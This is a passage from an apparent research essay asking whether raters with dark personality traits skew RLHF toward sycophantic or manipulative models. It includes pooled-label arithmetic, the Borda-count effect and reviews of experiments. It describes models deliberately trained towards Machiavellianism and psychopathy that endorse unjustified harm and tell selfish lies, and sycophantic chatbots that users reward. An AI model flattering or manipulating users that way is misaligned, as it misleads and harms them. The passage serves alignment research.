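|---|---|---|---|
| Not enjoying others' pain | −0.20* | −0.16* | −0.31* |
| Sharing others' feelings | −0.20* | 0.03 | −0.13* |
| Understanding others' feelings | dropped | 0.14* | dropped |
| Accepting harm for a greater good | 0.13* | dropped | dropped |
| Accepting unjustified harm | 0.01 | 0.06 | dropped |
| Telling selfish lies | dropped | 0.09* | dropped |
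| Telling helpful truths | 0.02 | dropped | dropped |
| Variance predicted in people left out of the fit | 26% | −9% | 54% |

The empathy results fit the indifference hypothesis best. People who scored higher on any of the three traits were more likely to report enjoying others' pain, and those high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy also shared others' feelings less. But the SD3 and the empathy scale are both questionnaires with items about callousness, so part of the 54% for psychopathy probably comes from people giving the same answer to similar questions. That part is only weak evidence of how they would rate anything.

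The dilemmas avoid some of this overlap, but the evidence from them is weaker. People higher in Machiavellianism were more willing to accept harm for a greater good, but hardly more willing to accept unjustified harm (coefficient 0.01). This suggests that they weigh harm against benefits rather than enjoy it, which counts against similarity. It supports indifference only modestly, because answer B hurts one partner to enrich the other, which is closer to unjustified harm than to harm for a greater good.

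People higher in narcissism told more selfish lies in the deception game. However, the narcissism model's figure of −9% means that it predicted new people's scores worse than guessing the average for everyone. The researchers treat the lying result as a real feature of narcissism, but it needs replication because the model predicted so poorly and participants had only three chances to lie. The liars also kept the money, whereas a rater who prefers a deceptive answer in someone else's conversation earns nothing from the deception. The result therefore bears more on self-interest than on indifference.

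For psychopathy, the LASSO model dropped every measure from the dilemmas and the deception game, which means that participants' choices added nothing detectable to what their empathy scores already predicted. People high in psychopathy might still have accepted more harm than others did, because LASSO can drop a measure when a related one, here perhaps low empathy, carries the same information.

Indifferent raters may also be consistent. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people high in dark traits decided more consistently across dilemmas and were less emotionally involved. If they are as consistent when they compare answers, their labels would affect what the model learns more than careless labels would.

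These findings apply only partly to paid rating. The dilemmas asked people whether they would endorse a harmful act, with no employer's rules to follow. A rater only compares two texts and has no part in the harm, which could make it easier to be indifferent. But a rater also has guidelines, and someone who doesn't care much about harm has little reason to defy them on principle.

### Self-interest: does narcissism go with a taste for flattery?

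Narcissistic users might rate sycophantic answers especially highly. The largest experiments on sycophancy measured how well people liked such answers, but not narcissism.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that other people had judged to be their fault, then read an AI response telling them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that defended or criticised their conduct.

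Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. The estimated difference on a scale from 1 to 7 was 0.64 points for the imagined dispute and 0.46 for the real one. They were also 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again, even though it made them less willing to apologise or make amends.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether these effects depended on participants' Big Five traits, age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI or use of AI. None of these significantly changed how much people preferred the sycophantic responses. Agreeableness, gender and AI use predicted some ratings, but in the same way for both kinds of response.

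This does not rule out an effect of narcissism. Low agreeableness is related to narcissism but is a poor substitute for it, and the experiments measured all five traits with only ten questions. The experiments could also have missed fairly large differences between people. In the live experiment, the effect on quality had a standard error of about 0.10 points, and a difference in that effect across one standard deviation of a trait would have about the same standard error. A true difference of 0.20 points, over 40% of the average effect, would therefore have had only about an even chance of reaching significance, even before correction for multiple tests.

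The imagined dispute is slight evidence that vanity is not the main explanation. Participants had no reputation at stake, yet the sycophantic responses had at least as large an advantage as in real conflicts. However, the two experiments used different responses, and participants in the imagined dispute were trying to see it from the user's point of view, which raters judging a stranger's conversation may not do.

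Another limitation is that both experiments compared approval with criticism, so they can't show whether people like praise or dislike blame. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral system that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of the paper's studies, 500 people each talked briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, without labels and in random order. The sycophantic system was the one that 54.6% would most like to keep talking to, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

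Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that more agreeable people were more affected by sycophancy. But the main outcomes of that study included whether participants felt understood by other people and whether they preferred AI to friends for advice, so it did not test who rates flattering answers highly.

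### Ordinary preferences as a rival explanation

The sycophancy experiments support the view that bad training signals can come from preferences most raters share, not just from raters high in dark traits. If most people reward flattery, a developer could remove every narcissistic rater and still train a flattering model. If only one rater in ten liked flattery and the rest were indifferent to it, each of those who liked it would have to score flattering responses 4.6 points higher on a seven-point scale to raise the average rating by the 0.46 points seen in the live experiment.

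However, the general taste for flattery has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. Chatbot developers often set such versions through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model.

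On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version about 0.8 points lower than the baseline on respect and about 0.6 points lower on satisfaction. The sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. But the baseline was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral. Participants may have been satisfied with that much agreement and indifferent to more. The study also did not vary tone separately from agreement, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone.

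Narcissism could still matter if most people are satisfied with moderate agreement but narcissistic users reward extreme praise. An experiment could test this by measuring participants' narcissism and comparing their ratings of the baseline and the strongly sycophantic version. A difference that appeared only among narcissistic participants would support the self-interest hypothesis, even if everyone disliked blunt disagreement.

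The rival explanation is also stronger for sycophancy than for other malevolent output. Most people enjoy agreement, but the studies of dark traits show that they generally dislike deceit and cruelty. Unusual raters could therefore contribute little to flattery but more to manipulation. The two can overlap when a user asks for approval of a deceitful plan and the model gives it.

### Personality in workplace appraisals

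Most of these participants were giving personal opinions. Supervisors who appraise their staff are more like paid raters, because judging is part of their job and they often have criteria to follow. *Does Rater Personality Matter?*, a meta-analysis of the research on supervisors by Harari, Rudolph and Laginess, found that raters' Big Five traits accounted for between 6% and 22% of the variance in performance ratings. More agreeable supervisors gave higher ratings, according to Lab Manager's *Supervisors' Personality Traits Can Have an Outsized Influence on Job Performance Appraisal* (2014).

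This is good evidence that professional judgements can vary with the judge's personality, but the percentages would probably be different for preference labels. An agreeable supervisor might inflate a score to avoid an argument with someone they have to work with, while raters of AI answers have no such relationship.

Dark traits go with low agreeableness, and disagreeable supervisors rate more harshly, which also counts against the idea that dark raters are permissive. But if dark raters were equally harsh on everyone, their ranking of employees would not change. A closer parallel to RLHF would be a choice between an honest salesperson and a manipulative one with better sales. Average appraisal scores cannot show which one a Machiavellian manager would promote.

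## Calculation: how far a minority of raters can move the reward

If raters high in dark traits choose manipulative answers more often than other raters, their effect on the reward model depends on how many labels they supply and how closely divided the other raters are. Nobody seems to have measured either quantity for RLHF raters, but arithmetic can show which values would matter. A few percent of unusual raters make a visible difference when the others are nearly tied, but almost none when the others clearly prefer the honest answer.

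### How common high scores are

More than two million people have taken a D questionnaire on its creators' website. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of them score at least 4 out of 5, roughly the score someone gets by agreeing with all the dark statements and disagreeing with all the kind ones. Visitors choose to take the test, so they may not be typical. The post also argues that people usually understate their dark traits.

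Other estimates depend heavily on the cut-off. The same post cites a meta-analysis that put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults across all instruments but 1.2% on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which critics say gives too much weight to crime. In one survey of 43,093 Americans, 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if at least one symptom had to cause problems, and 1.0% if every symptom had to. Neumann (2020) cites an older estimate that 5% to 25% of people have elevated dark traits.

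Two studies report average SD3 scores for crowd workers. Garcia and Rosenberg (2016), in *The dark cube*, tested 997 workers on Mechanical Turk, and Garcia and González Moraga (2017), in *The Dark Cube*, tested another 300. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Sample | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and Rosenberg, 997 workers | 2.98 (0.67) | 2.73 (0.65) | 1.86 (0.60) |
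| Garcia and González Moraga, 300 workers | 2.98 (0.71) | 2.72 (0.69) | 1.82 (0.60) |

If the scores in the larger sample followed a bell curve, about 6% of workers would score above 4 on Machiavellianism, 2% or 3% on narcissism and well under 1% on psychopathy. The psychopathy estimate is the roughest, because those scores bunch near the bottom of the scale.

A looser cut-off produces a much larger group. Garcia and Rosenberg label workers "maleficent" if they scored above the sample's median on all three traits, and 23.3% of the workers did. But the median for psychopathy was only 1.78, so a worker could get the label while disagreeing with most of the psychopathy statements.

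Companies screen RLHF raters and often recruit them in other countries, so they may differ from these workers. The calculations below therefore use several values for the share of high-scoring raters. A share of 3% or 5% is reasonable for people with extreme scores, while 30% is plausible only under a very loose definition of "high".

### Users who supply labels

Chatbot users may also supply labels. Lodoen and Orchard say that when ChatGPT asks users to choose between two responses, the choices are used to train a reward model. If so, people high in dark traits might supply a larger share of these labels than their share of the population, because they seem to use AI more.

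*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues examined up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up about 1% of the students' page visits and 0.44% of the public's. Students who used AI more scored slightly higher on narcissism and psychopathy. Those who made over 4% of their visits to AI sites scored much higher than other students on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The pattern was weaker in the public sample, where only Machiavellianism had a modest link with use. The data covered only web visits in Chrome, not phone apps, and the researchers did not know what anyone asked the AI.

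Kırcaburun (2026), in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, surveyed 677 people who used AI several times a week. Problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut down, correlated with narcissism (0.29) and Machiavellianism (0.19), but not significantly with psychopathy. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* (2026) reports similar correlations for narcissism (0.33) and Machiavellianism (0.14). None of these correlations measures how much people use AI, and most of Kırcaburun's participants reported few problems.

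The second of these papers also found that every antagonistic trait it measured was associated with unethical uses of AI. This could matter more than the amount of use. Users label answers to their own requests, so if people high in dark traits ask for help with manipulation more often, they will supply an especially large share of the labels on manipulative answers.

In a hypothetical example, 3% of users are high scorers, and each supplies three times as many labels as any other user. Together they supply 8.5% of all labels. If their labels are also twice as likely as other users' labels to concern requests for manipulation, they supply about 16% of the labels on those requests.

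### The pooled choice rate

Let s be the share of labels that come from high scorers. Other raters choose the malevolent answer at the rate p0, and high scorers choose it at the rate p1. The rate in the pooled labels is

p = (1 − s)p0 + s·p1

The pooled rate equals p0 + s(p1 − p0), where s is the high scorers' share of the labels, p1 is their rate and p0 is everyone else's. High scorers therefore move the pooled rate by their share multiplied by the difference between the two rates. If they supply 3% of the labels and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, the pooled rate moves by 0.6 percentage points.

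If p0 is below 0.5 and p1 is above it, the majority flips to the malevolent answer when

s > (0.5 − p0) / (p1 − p0)

If p1 is also below 0.5, no share of high scorers can flip it. This may usually be the case for blatant manipulation, because antagonistic people in the psychology experiments still mostly preferred good conduct.

Two invented cases show how much a minority's effect on the reward depends on the other raters. Both use the earlier example of a user who wants to buy out his business partner, where answer A is honest and answer B is manipulative.

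In the clear case, high scorers choose B 40% of the time and other raters choose it 20% of the time. If high scorers supply 5% of the labels, raters overall choose B 21% of the time. If p is the rate at which raters choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when B scores below A. Including the high scorers moves the gap from −1.39 to −1.32.

In the near tie, high scorers choose B 65% of the time and other raters choose it 45% of the time. The pooled rate for B is 45.6% if high scorers supply 3% of the labels and 51% if they supply 30%. B becomes the majority choice once high scorers supply more than 25% of the labels.

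A 3% minority can therefore flip only pairs that are extremely close. If high scorers chose B 20 points more often than the other raters, the others would have to choose it at least 49.4% of the time. Even if the high scorers chose B every time, the others would have to choose it about 48.5% of the time.

It is hard to say how many pairs are that close. In PluriHarms, 18.6% of verdicts changed when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, but most of the prompts were deliberately borderline, so that figure is a poor guide. In RLHF, close pairs probably involve subtle faults, such as a slightly flattering reply or a sales message that leaves something out.

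### From the reward gap to the model's answers

The effect of a small change in reward on the policy depends on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. This penalty is usually β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution is from the starting model's.

With only two possible answers, the best policy is easy to find. Let q be the probability that the policy writes B, q0 the probability that the starting model writes it, and g the reward of B minus the reward of A. Leaving out a constant, the average reward minus the penalty, which training maximises, is

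q·g − β[q ln(q/q0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q0))]

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence. It is zero when q equals q0 and grows as they separate. At the maximum, a small increase in q gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = [q0/(1 − q0)] × exp(g/β)

This is the KL-regularised optimum. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, the trained policy writes B exactly as often as the pooled raters chose it. The table keeps the equal starting odds but uses a weaker penalty, β = 0.1.

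| Invented case | High scorers' share of labels | Pooled rate for B | Reward gap | Policy's probability of writing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 20% | −1.39 | 1 in a million |
| Clear | 5% | 21% | −1.32 | 1.8 in a million |
| Near tie | 0% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| Near tie | 3% | 45.6% | −0.18 | 15% |
| Near tie | 30% | 51% | 0.04 | 60% |

In the near tie, a 3% share of the labels raises the probability of the manipulative answer from about 12% to 15%, although the majority still prefers the honest answer. A 30% share raises it to 60%. In the clear case, the probability nearly doubles but stays negligible.

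Assuming equal starting odds favours the manipulative answer. If the starting model writes B only once in 1,000 attempts, the 30% share raises its probability from about 0.013% to 0.15%. The odds again rise elevenfold, but the model still rarely gives the manipulative answer. Earlier training that makes malevolent answers rare therefore protects against unusual labels later.

Real training also differs from this calculation because the policy can write far more than two answers, and the reward model scores each one partly by how closely it resembles answers in other pairs. If raters clearly reject manipulation in most pairs, the reward model may learn to penalise it in close pairs too. The opposite could happen if high scorers consistently reward a style that appears in many near ties.

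### Extreme raters or the average rater

The formula for p divides raters into two groups, but trait scores are continuous. The effect may also be continuous, with each extra point of Machiavellianism making manipulation slightly more attractive to a rater. In that case, the pool's average score matters much more than the few raters with the highest scores.

To see why, let t be a rater's trait score, in standard deviations above or below the population average. Assume that each standard deviation adds b to the rater's reward gap in favour of B. If a person with an average score chooses B with probability p, then for small b another rater chooses it with a probability of about

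p + p(1 − p)·b·t

Averaging over the pool replaces t with the pool's average score. Two pools with the same average therefore produce nearly the same labels, even if one consists of moderate scorers and the other mixes very low scorers with a few very high ones. The spread of scores affects the labels only through terms in b², which are tiny when b is small.

Take an invented slope of b = 0.2 and a pair on which the average person chooses B 20% of the time. The approximation then gives these results:

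- Removing the top 3% of scorers from a typical pool lowers its average by about 0.07 standard deviations and the rate for B by 0.2 percentage points.
- Recruiting a pool that scores half a standard deviation higher throughout raises the rate by 1.6 points, about seven times as much.

Ordinary recruitment decisions could therefore matter more than screening out people with extreme scores. Men scored higher than women on all three dark traits among the 3,698 Mechanical Turk workers in *The (mis)measurement of the Dark Triad Dirty Dozen*. In Kırcaburun's sample, sex correlated at 0.16 with psychopathy, which implies that men scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. Changing a pool from half men to all men would raise average psychopathy by about 0.16 standard deviations, more than twice as much as removing the top 3% of scorers would lower it. At the slope above, this would add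 only half a percentage point to the rate for B. This estimate assumes that men and women with the same psychopathy score would label alike.

The effect may not be linear. Perhaps people who score from 1 to 3.5 all reject manipulation equally and only those above 4 tolerate it. The two-group formula would then describe the effect better, and removing the extreme scorers would remove the whole effect. We can't tell from the correlations in the studies so far, because a correlation summarises the data with a straight line whatever the true shape is.

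### Who labels what

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair. If raters receive pairs at random, the pooling formula still describes the average over many similar pairs. A high scorer's label is the only one on its pair, but other raters' labels on similar pairs counteract its effect on the reward model. They counteract it less if the reward model memorises individual pairs instead of learning what they have in common.

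Single labels also make a small trait effect hard to detect. In the near tie, high scorers with a 3% share shift the pooled rate by 0.6 points. An analyst would need more than 27,000 labels on such pairs for that shift to reach two standard errors, and would have to know beforehand the rate without the high scorers.

With several labels per pair, a developer can keep them all or take a majority vote. Keeping them all leaves the expected reward gap unchanged and shows which pairs people disagree on. A majority vote exaggerates the pool's overall preference. If five random raters vote on each pair in the clear case, B wins 5.8% of the majority votes without high scorers and 6.6% when they supply 5% of the labels. With single labels, B wins 20% and 21%. In the near tie with a 30% share, B wins 51.9% of the majority votes instead of 51% of single labels. Voting therefore reduces a minority's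 influence when most raters disagree with it, but doesn't protect against a minority that has already tipped the balance.

A few prolific raters can make the effective pool much smaller than the number of raters in it. If three of 100 raters are high scorers and everyone does the same amount of work, those three supply 3% of the labels. If each of them does ten times as much work as each of the other 97, they supply about 24%, just short of the 25% needed to flip the near tie.

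Luck also matters more in a small pool. If four raters share the work equally and each has a 3% chance of being a high scorer, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them is. That person would supply a quarter of the labels and bring the near tie to exactly 50%. In a pool of 20 equally busy raters, at least five would have to be high scorers to have the same effect, and the chance of that is less than one in 1,000. Limiting how many labels one person can supply would reduce this risk without personality testing.

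### When the crowd corrects itself

Developers have sometimes relied on a varied crowd of raters rather than on strict selection. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on Anthropic's approach. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They banned a few who supplied very poor data but did not select workers for agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

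Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when a reward model is trained on pooled labels from raters who differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model, including the rater's identity. They prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, assuming that it can fit any pattern, that labels are unlimited, and that comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs of answers. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

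Some differences between raters cancel out. If these differences act as independent noise with the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. Random misjudgements roughly fit this description. A dark trait would not, because it would push ratings of manipulative answers in one direction and leave most other ratings unchanged.

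Pooling also loses most of the information about how strongly people feel. A rater who loves manipulation and a rater who slightly prefers it both record the same choice. This limits the influence of a few extreme people, but also, equally, that of strong objections. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the students who need the information value it far more than the others mind seeing it. In the same way, a slight preference for a slick, misleading sales message among 55% of raters would outweigh strong disgust among the other 45%.

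With more than two answers, a minority can win even when most raters prefer the honest answer to the manipulative one. Add a vague, useless answer C to the buyout example, and let 100 raters compare every pair:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | A (honest) | B (manipulative) | C (useless) |
| 35 | B (manipulative) | C (useless) | A (honest) |

A wins 65 comparisons against B and 65 against C, a total of 130. B wins 35 against A and all 100 against C, a total of 135. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although 65% of raters prefer A to B. Any minority larger than a third is enough to put B first here. With eight useless answers instead of one, a minority larger than a tenth would be enough.

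Few people would sincerely rank an honest answer below a useless one, but a rater who wanted B to win would have a reason to do it anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Machiavellian raters might be the most willing to do so. But a contract rater gains little from changing a model's manners and risks losing the job if the employer checks the labels.

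To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested these models on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The models were not given the standard used for each pair. In one version of the model, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the data were mixed, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. The drop showed that the mixed labels followed different standards.

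They also tried ranking answers by the pessimistic end of their ranges, which penalises answers that score very badly by some standard. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The best pessimistic version did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

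A small group of dark raters would be harder to detect than this even split between two objectives. If a share s of raters scores an answer d points differently from the rest, that difference adds s(1 − s)d² to the variance. A 3% minority adds 0.029d², about an eighth of the 0.25d² that an even split adds. Pessimistic ranking could also backfire. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the lowest 1% of their ranges, so a 3% minority that hated honest answers could in principle lower those answers' ranking. Raters who are merely indifferent to manipulation would not have that effect, because they don't strongly object to honest answers.

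## Training experiments: does a difference between raters reach the model?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a model learns whatever its raters' labels contain. Researchers can test this by training two models on feedback from different groups and comparing them. One experiment did this with groups based on sex, politics and ethnicity, and found small differences between the models. Training a dark trait into a model directly has much larger effects. Ordinary human feedback can also make a model worse in some ways, even when nobody has picked unusual raters.

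### One model for each group of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers from a pool of 1,761, and about three people rated each answer. They rated toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts were about gender, and some were hostile. The uncensored language model that wrote the answers was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the pool covered a wide range of attitudes.

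The groups gave somewhat different ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If women had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, men would have about a 45% chance. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'.

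To test whether such differences reach a model, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of answers, so they treated the better-rated answer in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected. They repeated this with seven uncensored models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as absent (0) or present (1). In a check on 50 answers, it agreed with two human experts 85% of the time.

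| Feedback compared | Measure | Difference between the trained models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's against men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's | 0.002 |
| Liberals' against conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' | 0.010 |
| White against Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White raters' | 0.001 |

A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness amounts to about one answer in 20. The toxicity difference is 3.5 points on a scale of 100. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, about seven times as much. The comparison is rough because the full dataset was bigger than either group's, but receiving any feedback seems to have mattered much more than which group gave it.

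These models also learned from only one group. If an unusual group supplied 3% of the labels in a mixed pool, and the difference fell in proportion to the group's share, a difference of 0.035 would shrink to about 0.001.

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's (p = 0.860). Likewise, models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity from those trained on conservatives' (p = 0.500).

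The second of these results is more informative. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the model's emotional awareness by 0.083 and lowered its toxicity by about 0.146. If the gap in emotional awareness between liberals' and conservatives' models had come with a proportional gap in toxicity, their toxicity would have differed by about 0.086. A test as precise as the one for women's and men's feedback would easily have detected that. The equivalent effect of a toxicity gap on emotional awareness would have been only about 0.01, too small to detect. The effect of raters' personality traits might therefore be similarly narrow, and researchers who tested a model only for rudeness could miss a change in how often it manipulates people.

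### What could have caused the differences

General leniency is unlikely to explain the difference, because it cancels out when answers are paired for DPO. The groups must have ranked some answers differently, or one group's ratings must have been noisier, which weakened the training signal.

Noise in the ratings does not explain the differences between models well either. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On toxicity, women and men both scored 0.38. Liberals agreed with each other slightly more than conservatives did (0.39 against 0.33), which might have helped the model trained on their ratings. But Black raters also agreed more than White raters (0.44 against 0.35), and their model scored lower on emotional awareness. These figures are only for toxicity ratings, so noise in the emotional awareness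 ratings could still have contributed.

A more serious problem is that the seven models shared the same raters. The p-values indicate whether a difference holds across models trained on these raters, but not whether it would appear with another sample of people. This matters most for ethnicity, where 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A useful check would be to split one group at random, train a model on each half and measure how much the two models differ. If random halves often differ by 0.04, the differences in the table are weak evidence that the groups themselves differ.

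The scoring by GPT-4o-mini may also have been biased towards one group. People disagree about what counts as emotionally aware. If GPT-4o-mini's scores match liberals' judgements more closely than conservatives', a model trained on liberals' ratings will score higher even if both groups are equally satisfied with the models trained on their ratings. A study of dark traits would have the same problem, because someone has to decide which answers are manipulative. The people or rules used to decide this should be chosen without regard to what either group of raters likes.

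### Replacing demographic groups with trait groups

The design would work for dark traits if researchers gave every rater the SD3 and compared high scorers with low scorers. They would keep the common pool of answers, the equal numbers of ratings, the identical training and the several base models. The common pool would prevent either group from systematically seeing worse answers.

The rating task would have to change, because a rater can recognise manipulation without rejecting it. Raters would need to choose between two answers instead of describing them, and the answers should differ mainly in how manipulative they are.

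The experiment puts a loose upper limit on the effect of raters' psychopathy. Men score about a third of a standard deviation higher than women on this trait. If that gap alone caused the whole 0.035 difference in toxicity, and the effect were proportional to the gap, a gap of one standard deviation would cause a difference of about 0.105. The top and bottom quarters of raters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so models trained on their ratings would differ by about 0.27, which is more than the entire effect of training on everyone's ratings. Psychopathy can therefore explain at most part of the difference between men's and women's feedback.

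The training method and the handling of disagreement would also affect the result. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020 with the same ratings. A trait experiment that used the second method might find no effect simply because the labels hardly changed the model.

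A developer worried about unusual raters might also be tempted to keep only the answers on which everyone agrees. In this experiment, that nearly destroyed the benefit of the feedback:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One random person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
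| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The unanimous set may have done worse partly because it contained far fewer answers. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data cannot explain everything. An average partly reflects a strong objection from one rater, which a majority vote discards.

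### Training a dark trait directly

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* first studied people and linked dark traits to low empathy and to some choices in moral dilemmas. The researchers then trained models without collecting any preferences. They took questionnaires that measure one dark trait in people, used each statement as a prompt and supplied the answer that would score highest on that trait. They reworded some statements so that this answer was "strongly agree" half the time and "strongly disagree" the other half.

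The training sets had only 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. The researchers trained versions of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested each version five times. The SD3 shares no statements with the training sets. The table shows average SD3 scores, from 1 to 5, and how often the models endorsed harmful acts in moral dilemmas.

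| Trained towards | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Harm for a greater good | Unjustified harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 50% | 22% |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 71% | 54% |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 68% | 40% |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 71% | 50% |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 72% | 44% |

Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the training targeted, partly because the base models already scored highest on it. Psychopathy rose the most in every version, and the versions trained towards Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than those trained towards psychopathy. The training seems to have pushed the models towards something like the general factor D more than towards any one trait.

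The researchers argue that the models closely mirror people, but the results on the dilemmas support this only in part. In people, Machiavellianism was linked mainly to accepting harm for a greater good. In the models trained towards it, acceptance of unjustified harm rose by 32 percentage points, more than the 22-point rise for harm that serves a greater good.

The training may also have damaged the models. The researchers acknowledge that the models became less usable and followed instructions less well because they had adapted too closely to short answers. A model that answered at random would endorse half of all harmful acts, so the figures of 50% and 54% for unjustified harm could partly reflect random answers. Random answers could also partly explain the results of the deception game, in which models could tell up to three selfish lies. The base models told 1.03 on average and the versions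 trained towards narcissism told 1.62, close to the 1.5 expected by chance.

Random answers cannot explain the other results. A model answering at random would score near 3 on the SD3 and endorse about half of the greater-good dilemmas, but the dark versions were well above both. Versions trained on the opposite answers moved the other way, to an average SD3 score of 1.89.

### Why a tilt in preference labels is a weaker signal

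Just 36 questionnaire items can do this because each one gives the model the exact words to produce, and all 36 point to the same character. Preference datasets contain many thousands of labels, but each label only ranks two answers, and most other raters' labels rank the honest answer higher.

In the near tie from the previous calculation, high scorers with a 3% share raise the pooled choice rate for the manipulative answer from 45% to 45.6%, which changes six labels in every 1,000. In 6,000 comparisons, 36 labels would change, and the honest answer would still win most of the comparisons.

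A preference label also reflects many qualities of a response at once. A rater who picks the manipulative response may have liked its length, its layout or its opening line. The model can learn to link the preference to manipulation only if manipulative responses win consistently across pairs in which those other qualities vary. Training on questionnaire answers avoids this problem because the questionnaire's statements are directly about the trait.

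The questionnaire experiment is therefore a poor guide to how strongly raters' traits would affect a model. It is better evidence that if the labels did push consistently towards one dark trait, the others could follow. The narrow effects that Ali and colleagues found suggest that small differences between raters do not spread in this way, or not enough to measure.

### What ordinary feedback encourages

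Existing datasets give an idea of the other influences on labels that an effect of rater personality would have to compete with. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For each pair, an AI annotator marked which answer showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness. The researchers then checked how often people had chosen that answer.

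They express the result as a strength between −1 and 1:

strength = relevance × (2a − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and *a* is the share of those pairs in which people chose that answer. If 80% of pairs differ in length and people choose the longer answer in 60% of those, the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A strength of zero means the trait does not help predict people's choices.

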